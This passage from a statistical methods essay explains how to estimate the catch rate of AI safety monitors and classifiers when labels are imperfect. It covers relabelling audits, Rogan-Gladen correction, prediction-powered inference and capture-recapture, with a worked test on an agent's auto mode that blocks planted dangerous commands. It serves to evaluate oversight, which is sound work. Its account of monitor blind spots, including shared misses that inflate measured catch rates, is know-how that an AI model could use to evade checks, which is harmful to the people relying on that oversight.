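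| Classifier | True catch rate | With original labels | After rechecking disagreements | After rechecking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Right on 90% of each half | 90% | 82% | 91% | 90% |

Discrepant analysis raises the coin's measured catch rate from 50% to 55%. Of the 250 decisions that the coin passed despite a "harmful" label, 25 turn out to be harmless, and of the 250 that it flagged despite a "harmless" label, 25 turn out to be harmful. This leaves 275 catches and 225 misses. The better classifier's measured rate rises even more, but its original rate was too low and the new one is nearly right. Discrepant analysis can therefore bring a measured rate closer to the truth, but an evaluator who has rechecked only the disagreements can't tell whether it did.

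Relabelling only the cases where an evaluator disagrees with the human labels can raise its score but never lower it, even when the reviewers are blinded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of an automated evaluator that decides whether an attack has "jailbroken" a model, meaning that it got the model to give a harmful reply. The evaluator disagreed with the human labels on 84 replies. Reviewers labelled these again, seeing only the request and the reply. They reclassified 16 of the 74 apparent misses as not jailbroken, and two of the 10 apparent false alarms as jailbroken. Blinding makes each new label more credible, but all 18 changes improved the evaluator's score because each one turned a disagreement into an agreement.

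Suleymanov and colleagues audited their benchmarks in a similar way but without blinding. They reviewed cases where CourtGuard's label differed from the original, and changed the original only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They report changing 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, two sets of conversations with chatbots. These percentages match 22 of 150 and 39 of 270, so they appear to be shares of the whole samples, not just of the disagreements. There may be more errors among the labels that matched CourtGuard's, which this audit did not review.

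The changes raised the recall of CourtGuard's main version from 86.2% to 92.7% across all eight benchmarks, which contain 1,785 cases. The published counts imply that a net 37 cases moved from false alarms to catches and a net 55 from misses to correctly allowed replies. The next table shows how the same changes affected other systems.

| System | Recall, original labels | Recall, audited labels | Net labels changed in its favour |
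|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds) | 86.2% | 92.7% | 92 |
| Multi-agent voting (GPT-OSS-20B) | 87.8% | 94.0% | 86 |
| JailJudge, fine-tuned | 75.9% | 81.1% | 73 |
| WildGuard | 88.2% | 93.5% | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.2% | 75.0% | 52 |

The rival systems also agreed with most of the changes, which suggests that many of the changes were real corrections. This evidence is weaker because the systems may share assumptions about what is harmful, especially since the voting system runs on the same underlying model.

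The audit is least suitable for ranking the systems. If WildGuard rightly disagreed with a label and CourtGuard wrongly accepted it, the case never reached the auditors and still counts against WildGuard. Before the audit, CourtGuard's overall accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.7% for a voting system based on Llama-3-70B. After the audit, CourtGuard led by 90.7% to 89.2%. A fair comparison would require rechecking every case where any of the systems disagreed with the label, and a random sample of the rest.

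Beno handled a similar problem more cautiously. One reviewer went through one model's misses after the tests, but Beno left the disputed labels unchanged in the main results and analysed them separately.

Li and colleagues rechecked all 1,000 sessions in ATBench. Two reviewers examined each session, and a third settled any disagreement. They changed four labels from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Together, these changes can move a system's recall by less than one percentage point. Because every session was reviewed, the selection did not depend on any system's verdicts.

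The 99.5% figure may overstate how many of the original labels were right, because people who check an existing label may accept it more readily than people who label from scratch. Each session was generated to be either safe or unsafe, and a language model checked that the labels fitted the behaviour. The reviewers, all from the team that built the benchmark, then judged whether the session supported the existing label.

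The more detailed labels give some reason for this concern. For unsafe sessions, the reviewers also checked which of 14 types of failure had occurred, and they changed 67 of 497 labels, or 13%. Three other people then independently labelled 50 unsafe sessions, and their labels differed from the corrected ones 33% of the time. Some of that difference must come from overlapping categories, since the three also differed among themselves. Even so, the disagreement makes a catch rate for one type of failure much less certain than the overall rate.

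### When people disagree about what is harmful

Rechecking can't settle every dispute, because some labels differ for good reasons. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that their label changes often reflect different policies rather than mistakes. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks they audited, counts a reply as harmful only if it is an unambiguous example of the forbidden behaviour. Under the audit's policies, a reply that gives practical help can count as harmful even if it includes a disclaimer. Partial instructions for breaking into a computer could therefore count as harmful in the audit but not in HarmBench.

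If both standards are defensible, an evaluator should report the catch rate under each. A majority vote gives a single figure, but it may hide that two labellers applied one standard consistently and the third applied another. Separate figures also show whether the dispute affects the conclusion. In the table above, WildGuard has the highest recall under the original labels, but the voting system overtakes it under the audited ones. Llama Guard 4 is last under both, so its position does not depend on which labels are better.

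Labellers can read each decision once and still support several rates if they record facts instead of a single verdict. For a deletion, they can record whether it was reversible, whether the user asked for it and how much was lost. The evaluator can then calculate all three rows of the deletion table from one set of labels. Beno's separate labels for each rule allow the same kind of recalculation when an operator cares about only some hazards. The audit sample has to be large enough for the narrowest rule, because that rule may leave very few misses to count.

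The evaluator should choose the labelling rule before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to justify whichever rule gives the best catch rate. This matters most when deployment depends on a threshold. If a company requires a catch rate of at least 75%, the intervention in the deletion example passes under two of the rules and fails under the broadest. The company then has to decide whether it wants the check to stop deletions that users have asked for, which better labels won't resolve.

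## What wrong labels do to the rate and how to correct for them

Even after a company has settled on a rule, labellers sometimes apply it wrongly. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. The intervention blocks 45 of the 50, a catch rate of 90%, and also blocks 40 of the 9,950 harmless actions (0.4%). A labeller then goes through the whole log, recognises every harmful action, and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. On average, the labels look like this:

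| | Blocked | Allowed | Total | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |
| Harmless but labelled harmful | 0.4 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.4% |
| All labelled harmful | 45.4 | 104.1 | 149.5 | 30% |

The labeller is right about 99% of the actions, yet the measured catch rate is 30%. Harmless actions mislabelled as harmful outnumber the truly harmful ones two to one. The intervention correctly allowed nearly all of these mislabelled actions, so they count as misses.

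Overlooking real harm distorts the measured rate much less if it happens at random. A labeller who finds only 40 of the 50 harmful actions, and makes no other mistakes, will on average find 36 that the intervention blocked and four that it allowed. The measured rate is still 90%, though it is based on fewer cases.

False positives and false negatives can also cancel in the total number labelled harmful without cancelling in the catch rate. If a labeller misses 25 harmful actions at random and labels 25 harmless ones harmful, the total is right, but the measured catch rate is about 45%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a model to judge whether items that other models recommend exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the overall rate shifted by only four percentage points.

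### Deriving the correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave an adjustment. Let *h* be the truly harmful share of all actions, *s* the labeller's sensitivity and *c* the labeller's specificity. The share labelled harmful, *q*, combines correct and false labels:

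*q* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*)

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

A catch rate needs this correction twice, once for the blocked actions and once for all actions. Let *b* be the share of actions that the intervention blocked, and let *h*₁ and *q*₁ be the shares of blocked actions that are truly harmful and labelled harmful. Then

catch rate = *b* × *h*₁ / *h* = *b*(*q*₁ + *c* − 1) / (*q* + *c* − 1).

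The factor *s* + *c* − 1 appears in both corrections and cancels, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the labeller's sensitivity. In the example, *b* is 0.0085, *q*₁ is 45.4 / 85 = 0.534 and *q* is 0.01495. With *c* = 0.99, the formula gives 0.004455 / 0.00495, or 90%.

The factor cancels only if the labeller has the same false-positive and false-negative rates on blocked and allowed actions, that is, if the labeller's errors are independent of the intervention's verdict given the truth. Medical researchers call an equivalent formula the Staquet correction. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared it with one other method in simulations.

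### How precisely the specificity must be known

The next table shows the formula's results for the same labels with different values of *c*. The middle column shows the results if the labeller finds every harmful action.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful actions | Corrected catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 30% |
| 99.5% | 100 | 45% |
| 99.2% | 70 | 64% |
| 99.0% | 50 | 90% |
| 98.9% | 40 | 113% |
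| 98.5% | below zero | impossible (negative) |

The result is so sensitive because the denominator is the difference between two small numbers. The labeller called 1.495% of actions harmful, and an evaluator who assumes a specificity of 99% subtracts one percentage point as false positives. Assuming a slightly lower specificity brings the denominator close to zero.

Evaluators usually estimate specificity from a calibration set, a group of decisions that both trusted reviewers and the labeller have judged. Suppose the set contains 300 harmless actions and the labeller gets all of them right. By the rule of three, the labeller could still mislabel up to 1% of harmless actions, so the evaluator can't tell whether the catch rate is 30% or 90%. If the labeller gets ten wrong out of 1,000 harmless actions, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The corrected catch rate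 is 44% at the upper end of that interval, but the correction gives an impossible rate at the lower end. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 percentage points on either side of 99% takes about 9,500 harmless actions, so reviewers would have to label nearly the whole log.

Corrected rates can also be impossible in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether comments by two reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so any measured share of similar comments below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the analysis replaces with zero. Replacing impossible values is riskier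 for a catch rate, because an evaluator who changes 113% to 100% will report that the intervention catches every harmful decision.

An interval is more informative than a single corrected rate, provided it includes the uncertainty in the calibration. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples the papers and the labeller's error rates together 10,000 times. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws 200,000 plausible combinations of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity, which avoids treating a labeller as perfect just because it made no errors on the calibration set.

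The mix of harmful and harmless calibration cases also affects the width of the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a variance formula for the corrected harmful share, *h*, that weights uncertainty about specificity by (1 − *h*)² and uncertainty about sensitivity by *h*². Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore label a small pilot set, then divide the remaining reviews between harmful and harmless cases to make the interval as narrow as possible. If 0.5% of actions are harmful and the labeller errs equally often on both kinds, the best set has 199 harmless actions for every harmful one, which is also the expected ratio in a simple random sample of the log.

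### Error rates of real labellers

A specificity of 99% may be optimistic for a language model. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether email replies drafted by AI office assistants were safe, and a person labelled the same replies. There were 855 pairs of replies, each with one drafted without memory of earlier tasks and one drafted with it. Among the replies drafted without memory, the model caught 79 of the 83 that the person labelled unsafe, but it also marked 35 of the 772 safe ones as unsafe, a specificity of 95.5%.

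A labeller with these error rates would add about 450 false harms to the log of 10,000 actions and lower the measured catch rate from 90% to about 9%. The correction could not fix this figure because the judge's false-positive rate is too uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 3.3% to 6.2%, or about 330 to 620 false harms. That range is about 290 harms wide, several times the 50 real harms.

The judge did worse on replies drafted with memory, although the incoming emails were the same. The breakdown below is calculated from the published precision and recall. The by-source denominators in the last column are approximate because of rounding.

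| Source of emails | Safe replies wrongly flagged, no memory | Safe replies wrongly flagged, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practice (synthetic) | 32 of 376 (9%) | 52 of 311 (17%) |
| University registrar (synthetic) | 3 of 226 (1%) | 58 of 199 (29%) |
| Enron employee's mailbox | 0 of 170 (0%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| All | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

In about half of the disagreements, the judge flagged routine professional work. In another fifth, it cited information that was not in the reply. If an evaluator calibrated this judge on the registrar's emails without memory and applied the result to the replies with memory, they would subtract far too few false harms.

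Estimated error rates also depend on how reviewers choose which labels to check. In the CyberGym audit described earlier, reviewers checked 17% of the group that contained both wrong labels (25 tasks) but only 3.5% of the tasks labelled consistent. The estimated error rate is 2.2% unweighted and 0.85% when weighted to correct for this uneven sampling.

Both percentages divide by all labels, so neither is a specificity. In both errors, the models had reported an inconsistency where there was none, which corresponds to a false harm. If those are the only errors of this kind, the weighted counts give about 12 false labels among about 1,146 consistent tasks, or a specificity of 99.0%. The unweighted counts, two false labels among 42 consistent tasks, would give 95.2%. Even the weighted figure is imprecise, because two errors in 25 checks are compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 26%.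 The specificity could therefore be from about 96.7% to 99.9%, which includes most of the rows in the specificity table above.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* sensibly doesn't subtract estimated errors from its counts. The 90 checks leave out 107 tasks on which the two rounds of model labels disagreed. Experts decided the labels for those tasks, which were probably harder to label than the rest.

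*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that a correction can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Guo used two AI models to check the labels in sets of test images, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. This method found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet images that image classifiers had failed to recognise, but only 47% in a random selection. Its specificity was roughly 89% on the difficult images and 97% on the random ones.

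Guo then applied the judges to ImageNet-A, a separate set of difficult photographs. They rejected 4.0% of its labels, and correcting for their error rates on four sets of ImageNet images lowered this to between 0% and 3%. But a person who labelled 200 of the photographs without seeing the judges' verdicts could decide on 140, and found wrong labels on 14 of those (10%). The judges had caught only one of the 14. The uncorrected 4.0% was therefore closer to the human estimate than any of the corrected figures.

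The human annotator also made mistakes. In another part of the audit, the annotator judged that 41% of the images they could decide had a wrong label. But on control images with known status, they had missed four of 14 wrong labels. Dividing 41% by 10/14, the share of wrong labels they caught, raises the estimate to 57%. The interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because 14 controls are too few to measure the annotator's sensitivity precisely. In the study of recommended items, the labelling form displayed the model's output, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

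Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the calibration set and the log contain different proportions of harm, as long as the labeller's errors depend only on the truth. This would let a developer calibrate a labeller once and reuse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against doing this without checking. In one test, a model judge graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a standard quality measure that is zero for guessing, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler found a case where using shared calibration to compare models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

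A catch rate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the labeller's specificity was 99.2% on last year's agent and is 99.0% on this year's, perhaps because the new agent writes longer scripts. An evaluator who reuses the old figure will conclude that the catch rate is 64% when it is really 90%. Given how much the measured judges varied, calibrating on a fresh random sample from the log being studied is much safer than reusing an old calibration.

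### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample without estimating sensitivity or specificity at all. A model labels a large number of decisions and people label a small random sample, which the model labels too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a version that, for a harmful share, becomes

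estimate = human share in sample + *η* × (model share in the rest − model share in sample),

where each share is the proportion labelled harmful, and *η* controls how much the estimate relies on the model. If *η* is zero, only the human labels count. The estimate is unbiased for any *η* chosen beforehand, however bad the model is, because the model's average error is the same in a random sample as in the rest.

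In the example, 9,915 actions went through. The model labels 104 of them harmful, or about 1.05%. People read a random 2,000 of the 9,915 and on average find one harmful action that the intervention missed, while the model flags 21 of the same 2,000. With *η* = 1, the estimated harmful share is 1.05% + (1 − 21) / 2,000, or about 0.05%. This gives five misses and the correct catch rate of 90%.

The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 25 misses, compared with about five from the 2,000 human labels alone. The model labels far more harmless actions as harmful than there are misses, so its labels mostly add noise. With the best choice of *η*, about 0.04, they reduce the variance by only about 4% relative to using the human labels alone. If the model wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000, the reduction would be about two thirds.

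People could make better use of the model by reviewing all 104 actions it flagged and a random sample of the others, then weighting the results to account for the unequal chances of review. In the example, they would find all five misses. The random sample is still necessary because a real labeller will overlook some harm.

Zhang and colleagues use the method to watch a deployed model for a harmful rise in its error rate. Each period, the system uses a new batch of human labels to calculate a lower limit for the average error so far. It raises an alarm if that limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error plus a tolerance. The limits keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate and timely monitoring than with earlier methods in tests on images, language models and telecommunications. The same design could track an intervention's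 misses, but only if people keep labelling new random samples. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered estimates can become biased if the human-labelled cases come from a different distribution.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

Another approach estimates the harmful share and the labelling model's error rates together. It can use both decisions that a person and the model labelled and decisions that only the model labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes an unconstrained version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on how good or bad the model can be.

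Let *n*₁₁ be the number of decisions that both labelled harmful, *n*₁₀ the number that only the person did, *n*₀₁ the number that only the model did, and *n*₀₀ the number that neither did. Among the decisions without a human label, the model called *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless. The method looks for the values of *h*, *s* and *c* that maximise

*n*₁₁ log(*hs*) + *n*₁₀ log(*h*(1 − *s*)) + *n*₀₁ log((1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)) + *n*₀₀ log((1 − *h*)*c*) + *m*₁ log(*q*) + *m*₀ log(1 − *q*),

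where *q* is the share that the model should label harmful, from the first equation above. The larger this sum, the more probable the observed labels. An evaluator can estimate a catch rate by applying the method separately to blocked and allowed decisions.

Shen and colleagues allow *s* and *c* to vary only within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, which narrow as more labels arrive. These limits keep the estimate from drifting to an implausible value, but they bias it if they exclude the true error rates. The added stability usually outweighs this bias when there are few labels, but wrong limits do more harm than good when there are many. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, not intervals calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

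In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the constraints reduced mean squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A version that used separate error rates for decisions where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to roughly 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels.

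The gains may be smaller for an intervention that guards against rare harm. Shen and colleagues tested a very small classifier and an early chatbot, which probably fail much more than 0.5% of the time. Their analysis shows that when failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-positive rate causes most of the bias. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, an error in the false-positive rate causes 199 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity.

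In the example, suppose people label 2,000 random actions and the model wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. The 75% interval for the specificity then runs from about 98.7% to 99.2%. Within that range, the simple correction goes from 64% to an impossible value. The constraint alone therefore does little to narrow the estimate, which depends mainly on how many harmful actions the people found.

### When the labeller and the intervention miss the same cases

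The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes that the labeller's errors are independent of the intervention's, so it doesn't correct for mistakes they share, even when the specificity is known exactly. Suppose the intervention blocks 45 of 50 harmful actions, and the labeller recognises all 45 as harmful but only one of the five that the intervention allowed. With the correct specificity of 99%, the corrected catch rate is 98%, while the true rate is 90%.

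If *R* is the true catch rate, *s*₁ the labeller's sensitivity on catches and *s*₀ its sensitivity on misses, then correcting for false harms still leaves approximately

*R* × *s*₁ / (*R* × *s*₁ + (1 − *R*) × *s*₀).

The next table assumes that the labeller recognises 95% of the catches.

| Share of misses the labeller recognises | True catch rate 90% | True catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% |
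| 60% | 93% | 70% |
| 30% | 97% | 83% |
| 10% | 99% | 93% |

When an intervention and the labels miss the same harmful decisions, the corrected rate overstates a weak intervention's performance the most. In the bottom row, one intervention misses four times as much harm as the other, yet their corrected rates differ by only about five percentage points.

A general test of the labeller may not reveal the problem, because most known harms are catches. If the true catch rate is 90% and the labeller detects 95% of catches but only 30% of misses, its overall sensitivity is still 88.5%. Statistical models that estimate labeller errors without trusted labels often assume independence too.

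In Guo's results, the two judges found only one of the 14 wrong labels in ImageNet-A. This may be because people had already picked out clear photographs for the dataset by hand, so the wrong labels that remained had passed one check. Harmful actions that an intervention allowed have also passed one check, so a second model may be just as poor at finding them.

False alarms shared by the labeller and the intervention also inflate the rate. If the labeller wrongly labels as harmful half of the 40 harmless actions that the intervention blocked, and has a specificity of 99% on the other harmless actions, the corrected catch rate rises from 90% to 93%. The effect is larger for an intervention with more false alarms.

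To detect a shared blind spot, an evaluator needs misses that people found without the labeller's help. A dozen would be enough to distinguish a labeller that recognises 95% of them from one that recognises 30%. At five misses per 9,915 allowed actions, finding a dozen by random sampling would take about 24,000 reviews. Planted cases that the intervention failed to block take less work to collect, but they test the labeller only on the kinds of harm that the evaluator thought to plant.

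## Using two detectors to estimate what both missed

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two incomplete counts. Ecologists, for example, mark the fish in one catch, release them, and later take a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same calculation for two inspectors who look for faulty products. To estimate an intervention's catch rate, an evaluator can treat the intervention as one inspector and another classifier, or a person, as the other.

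Suppose a second detector examines every decision in the running example and finds 250 harmful ones, including 200 of the 400 that the intervention stopped. If those 250 are typical of all harmful decisions, the intervention stopped 80% of the total, which must then be 500. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful decisions that each detector found, and *n*₁₂ is the number that both found. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

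Dividing *n*₁ by this total gives a catch rate of *n*₁₂ / *n*₂, which is the relative catch rate among the second detector's finds. The formula therefore has the same weakness as claims based on employee reports.

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small, and undefined when there is none. Chapman's 1951 version avoids the undefined case:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*n*₁₂ + 1) − 1.

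*Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* (Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to suicides that two Cambodian newspapers reported in 2012. One paper reported 106, the other 64, and 12 appeared in both. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 534, but one more shared report would have lowered the estimate to 496 and one fewer would have raised it to 579. The standard 95% interval runs from 300 to 769. Sangnawakij and colleagues prefer a bootstrap that, thousands of times, simulates the whole population, discards the cases neither paper reported and estimates the total again. Its interval runs from 360 to 941.

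### What the formula assumes

Both detectors must examine the same decisions, and the evaluator must be able to match their findings. A shared log makes this easy, unless the detectors flag different steps of the same incident. Three other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

**The estimate assumes no false positives.** Suppose the second detector also flags 50 harmless decisions that the intervention allowed, and nobody checks them. Then *n*₂ is 300 and the estimated catch rate falls from 80% to 67%. If both detectors flag the same 50 harmless decisions, the estimate rises to 83% instead. Reviewers therefore need to confirm every flag. Disease registries have a similar problem, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) is about counts based on error-prone diagnostic signals.

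**Independence.** A harmful decision that one detector caught must be no more likely to be caught by the other than one it missed. Statisticians express this with an odds ratio,

(caught by both × missed by both) / (caught only by the first × caught only by the second),

which is 1 if the detectors are independent. A higher value means positive dependence, which makes the estimated total too small and the catch rate too high. A second detector that looks specifically for what the intervention tends to miss can cause the opposite error.

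**Equal catchability.** Each detector should be equally likely to catch any of the harmful decisions. This is stricter than necessary, because variation in a detector's chance of catching them causes bias only when the decisions that are easy for one detector tend to be easy or hard for the other. The next table splits the 500 harmful decisions into two invented groups.

| | Harmful | Intervention caught | Second detector caught | Both caught |
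|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Subtle | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 400 | 250 | 230 |

The detectors are independent within each group, so the formula gives the right total for each. Applied to the bottom row, it gives 435 harmful decisions and a catch rate of 92%, although the true rate is 80%. An evaluator could fix this by applying the formula to each group and adding the results, but logs rarely record how obvious each harm was.

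Disease surveillance has the same problem. According to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make reporting look more complete than it is. Surveillance is likely to miss milder cases of whooping cough in older patients, according to *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*.

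### A test where the truth is known

Anthropic's study of 1,053 planted commands allows a direct test of the method. Testers refused 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode alone stopped 800, and testers alone stopped six. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
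| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Someone evaluating real traffic would not know about the 110 commands that both detectors missed. The estimates below are calculated from the other counts, and Anthropic does not report them.

| Method | Total harmful commands | Auto mode's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only what either one caught | 943 | 99.4% |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 978 | 95.8% |
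| Chapman | 978 | 95.8% |
| Truth | 1,053 | 89.0% |

Capture-recapture estimates that 35 commands were missed by both detectors, less than a third of the true number, so it removes only about a third of the error from ignoring these shared misses. The standard 95% interval around Chapman's estimate of the total, 947 to 1,008, does not contain the true total.

The error comes from positive dependence between the detectors. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, an odds ratio of about 3.1. If the detectors had been independent, both would have caught about 127 of the same commands. The actual overlap was only ten higher, but that was enough to make the estimate 75 commands too low.

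The dependence probably arose because some commands looked more alarming than others. Session length is a less likely cause, since auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the dependence could be stronger among real harms, which range from obvious to barely recognisable.

In simulations by Sangnawakij and colleagues, all the methods performed poorly at odds ratios of about 3 or more. With an odds ratio of 3.5 and 250 true cases, the average Chapman estimate was about 188. More data does not remove this bias. At an odds ratio of 6.1, the estimate was about 29% too low whether there were 250 cases or 1,000.

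### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator that allows some cases to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of cases found exactly once, *f*₁, and exactly twice, *f*₂. For *M* rounds of detection, Böhning and van der Heijden (2015), in *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, give the formula

estimated number never found = ((*M* − 1) / *M*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

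The chance of detection may differ between cases, but for any one case it must be the same in every round. Differences between cases then make the estimate too low, so it is a lower bound. Böhning and van der Heijden simulated 200 cases, half with a 30% chance of detection per round and half with a 5% chance. The estimated total was 54 too low after five rounds and 34 too low after ten.

On the tester counts, Chao's formula gives 1,185 shared misses and a total of about 2,128. The formula is meant to give a lower bound, but this total is twice the true one and would put auto mode's catch rate at 44%. It fails because auto mode caught far more than the testers did. Lincoln-Petersen multiplies the number of commands only the testers caught by the number only auto mode caught, 6 × 800, while Chao's formula uses the square of their average, 403². The results agree only when those two counts are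 equal. *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, 2019) also shows that the estimator can severely overestimate a total when too many cases appear exactly once.

Repeated runs of one labelling model fit Chao's assumption better, because the model's chance of flagging a given decision stays the same from run to run. But extra runs won't reveal a kind of harm that the model can never detect.

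### Why the overlap cannot test itself

*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* (Mellou, Saranti-Papasaranti and colleagues, 2018) compared two lists of salmonella cases. Doctors had notified 3,161 cases, the national reference laboratory had recorded 3,444, and 1,809 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 6,017 cases. Mellou and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 1 and concluded that the lists were independent.

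This check is circular because the odds ratio requires the number of cases on neither list, which has to be estimated. If that number comes from Chapman's formula, the odds ratio is always *n*₁₂ / (*n*₁₂ + 1), which is almost 1 when the overlap is large. Chao's formula also gives almost 1 here, because the two lists are about the same length. For the tester study, Chapman's formula would give an odds ratio of 0.99 when the true one is 3.1.

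The two sources in the Greek data may even be negatively dependent, because doctors' notifications were less complete for private hospitals, while the laboratory's list was less complete for public ones. By itself, this pattern would make the estimated total too high.

An evaluator can instead choose a range of plausible odds ratios and multiply the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 35 by each one to get the corresponding number of shared misses.

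| Assumed odds ratio | Commands both missed | Auto mode's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 70 | 92.5% |
| 3.14 (true value) | 110 | 89.0% |
| 5 | 175 | 83.8% |
| 10 | 350 | 72.4% |

*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) uses limits on the odds ratio in this way to derive a range of totals. The limits have to come from outside knowledge, because every row fits the three observed counts equally well.

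A third detector supplies some of that knowledge. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three data sources for this reason. With three detectors there are seven observed counts, one for each combination that found a case. A common assumption is that the odds ratio between any two detectors is the same among the cases that the third found and those that it missed. The estimated number that all three missed is then

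(*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁),

where each subscript shows which detectors found the case, so that *n*₁₁₀ counts those that only the first two found.

This allows pairs of detectors to be dependent, but the assumption about all three still can't be tested. If another 1,000 harmful commands used a trick that no detector recognised, none of the seven counts would change. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers who cannot justify an assumption from the context should not publish an estimate.

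Independence is much easier to defend if the evaluator chooses at random which decisions the second detector reads. If careful reviewers read a random fifth of the 100,000 decisions in the running example, they should find about 100 harmful ones, about 80 of which the intervention stopped. The formula then gives the correct 80%, provided the reviewers recognise the harmful decisions the intervention missed as reliably as those it stopped. But this takes 20,000 reviews, so it doesn't avoid the work of a random audit.

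### Comparing detectors without counting the misses

An evaluator who wants to know which of two detectors is better does not need the total. If *N* is the unknown number of harmful commands, the ratio of auto mode's catch rate to the testers' is

(937 / *N*) / (143 / *N*) = 937 / 143 ≈ 6.6.

*N* cancels, and the result does not depend on the two detectors being independent. It requires only that both detectors judge the same decisions and that reviewers confirm which of the stopped decisions were harmful. If the commands count as independent cases, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 5.6 to 7.6.

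In live use, a second classifier often receives only the decisions the first one allowed, which rules out this comparison. A developer can solve this by running the second classifier on all decisions and logging its outputs without acting on them.

The ratio of catch rates does not show whether either detector is good enough. A ratio of 6.6 fits catch rates of 89% and 13.6%, but it would also fit 8.9% and 1.4% if *N* were ten times larger. Nor does it determine the ratio of misses. Testers missed 7.8 times as many commands as auto mode, but with *N* ten times larger and the same catches, they would have missed only 8% more.

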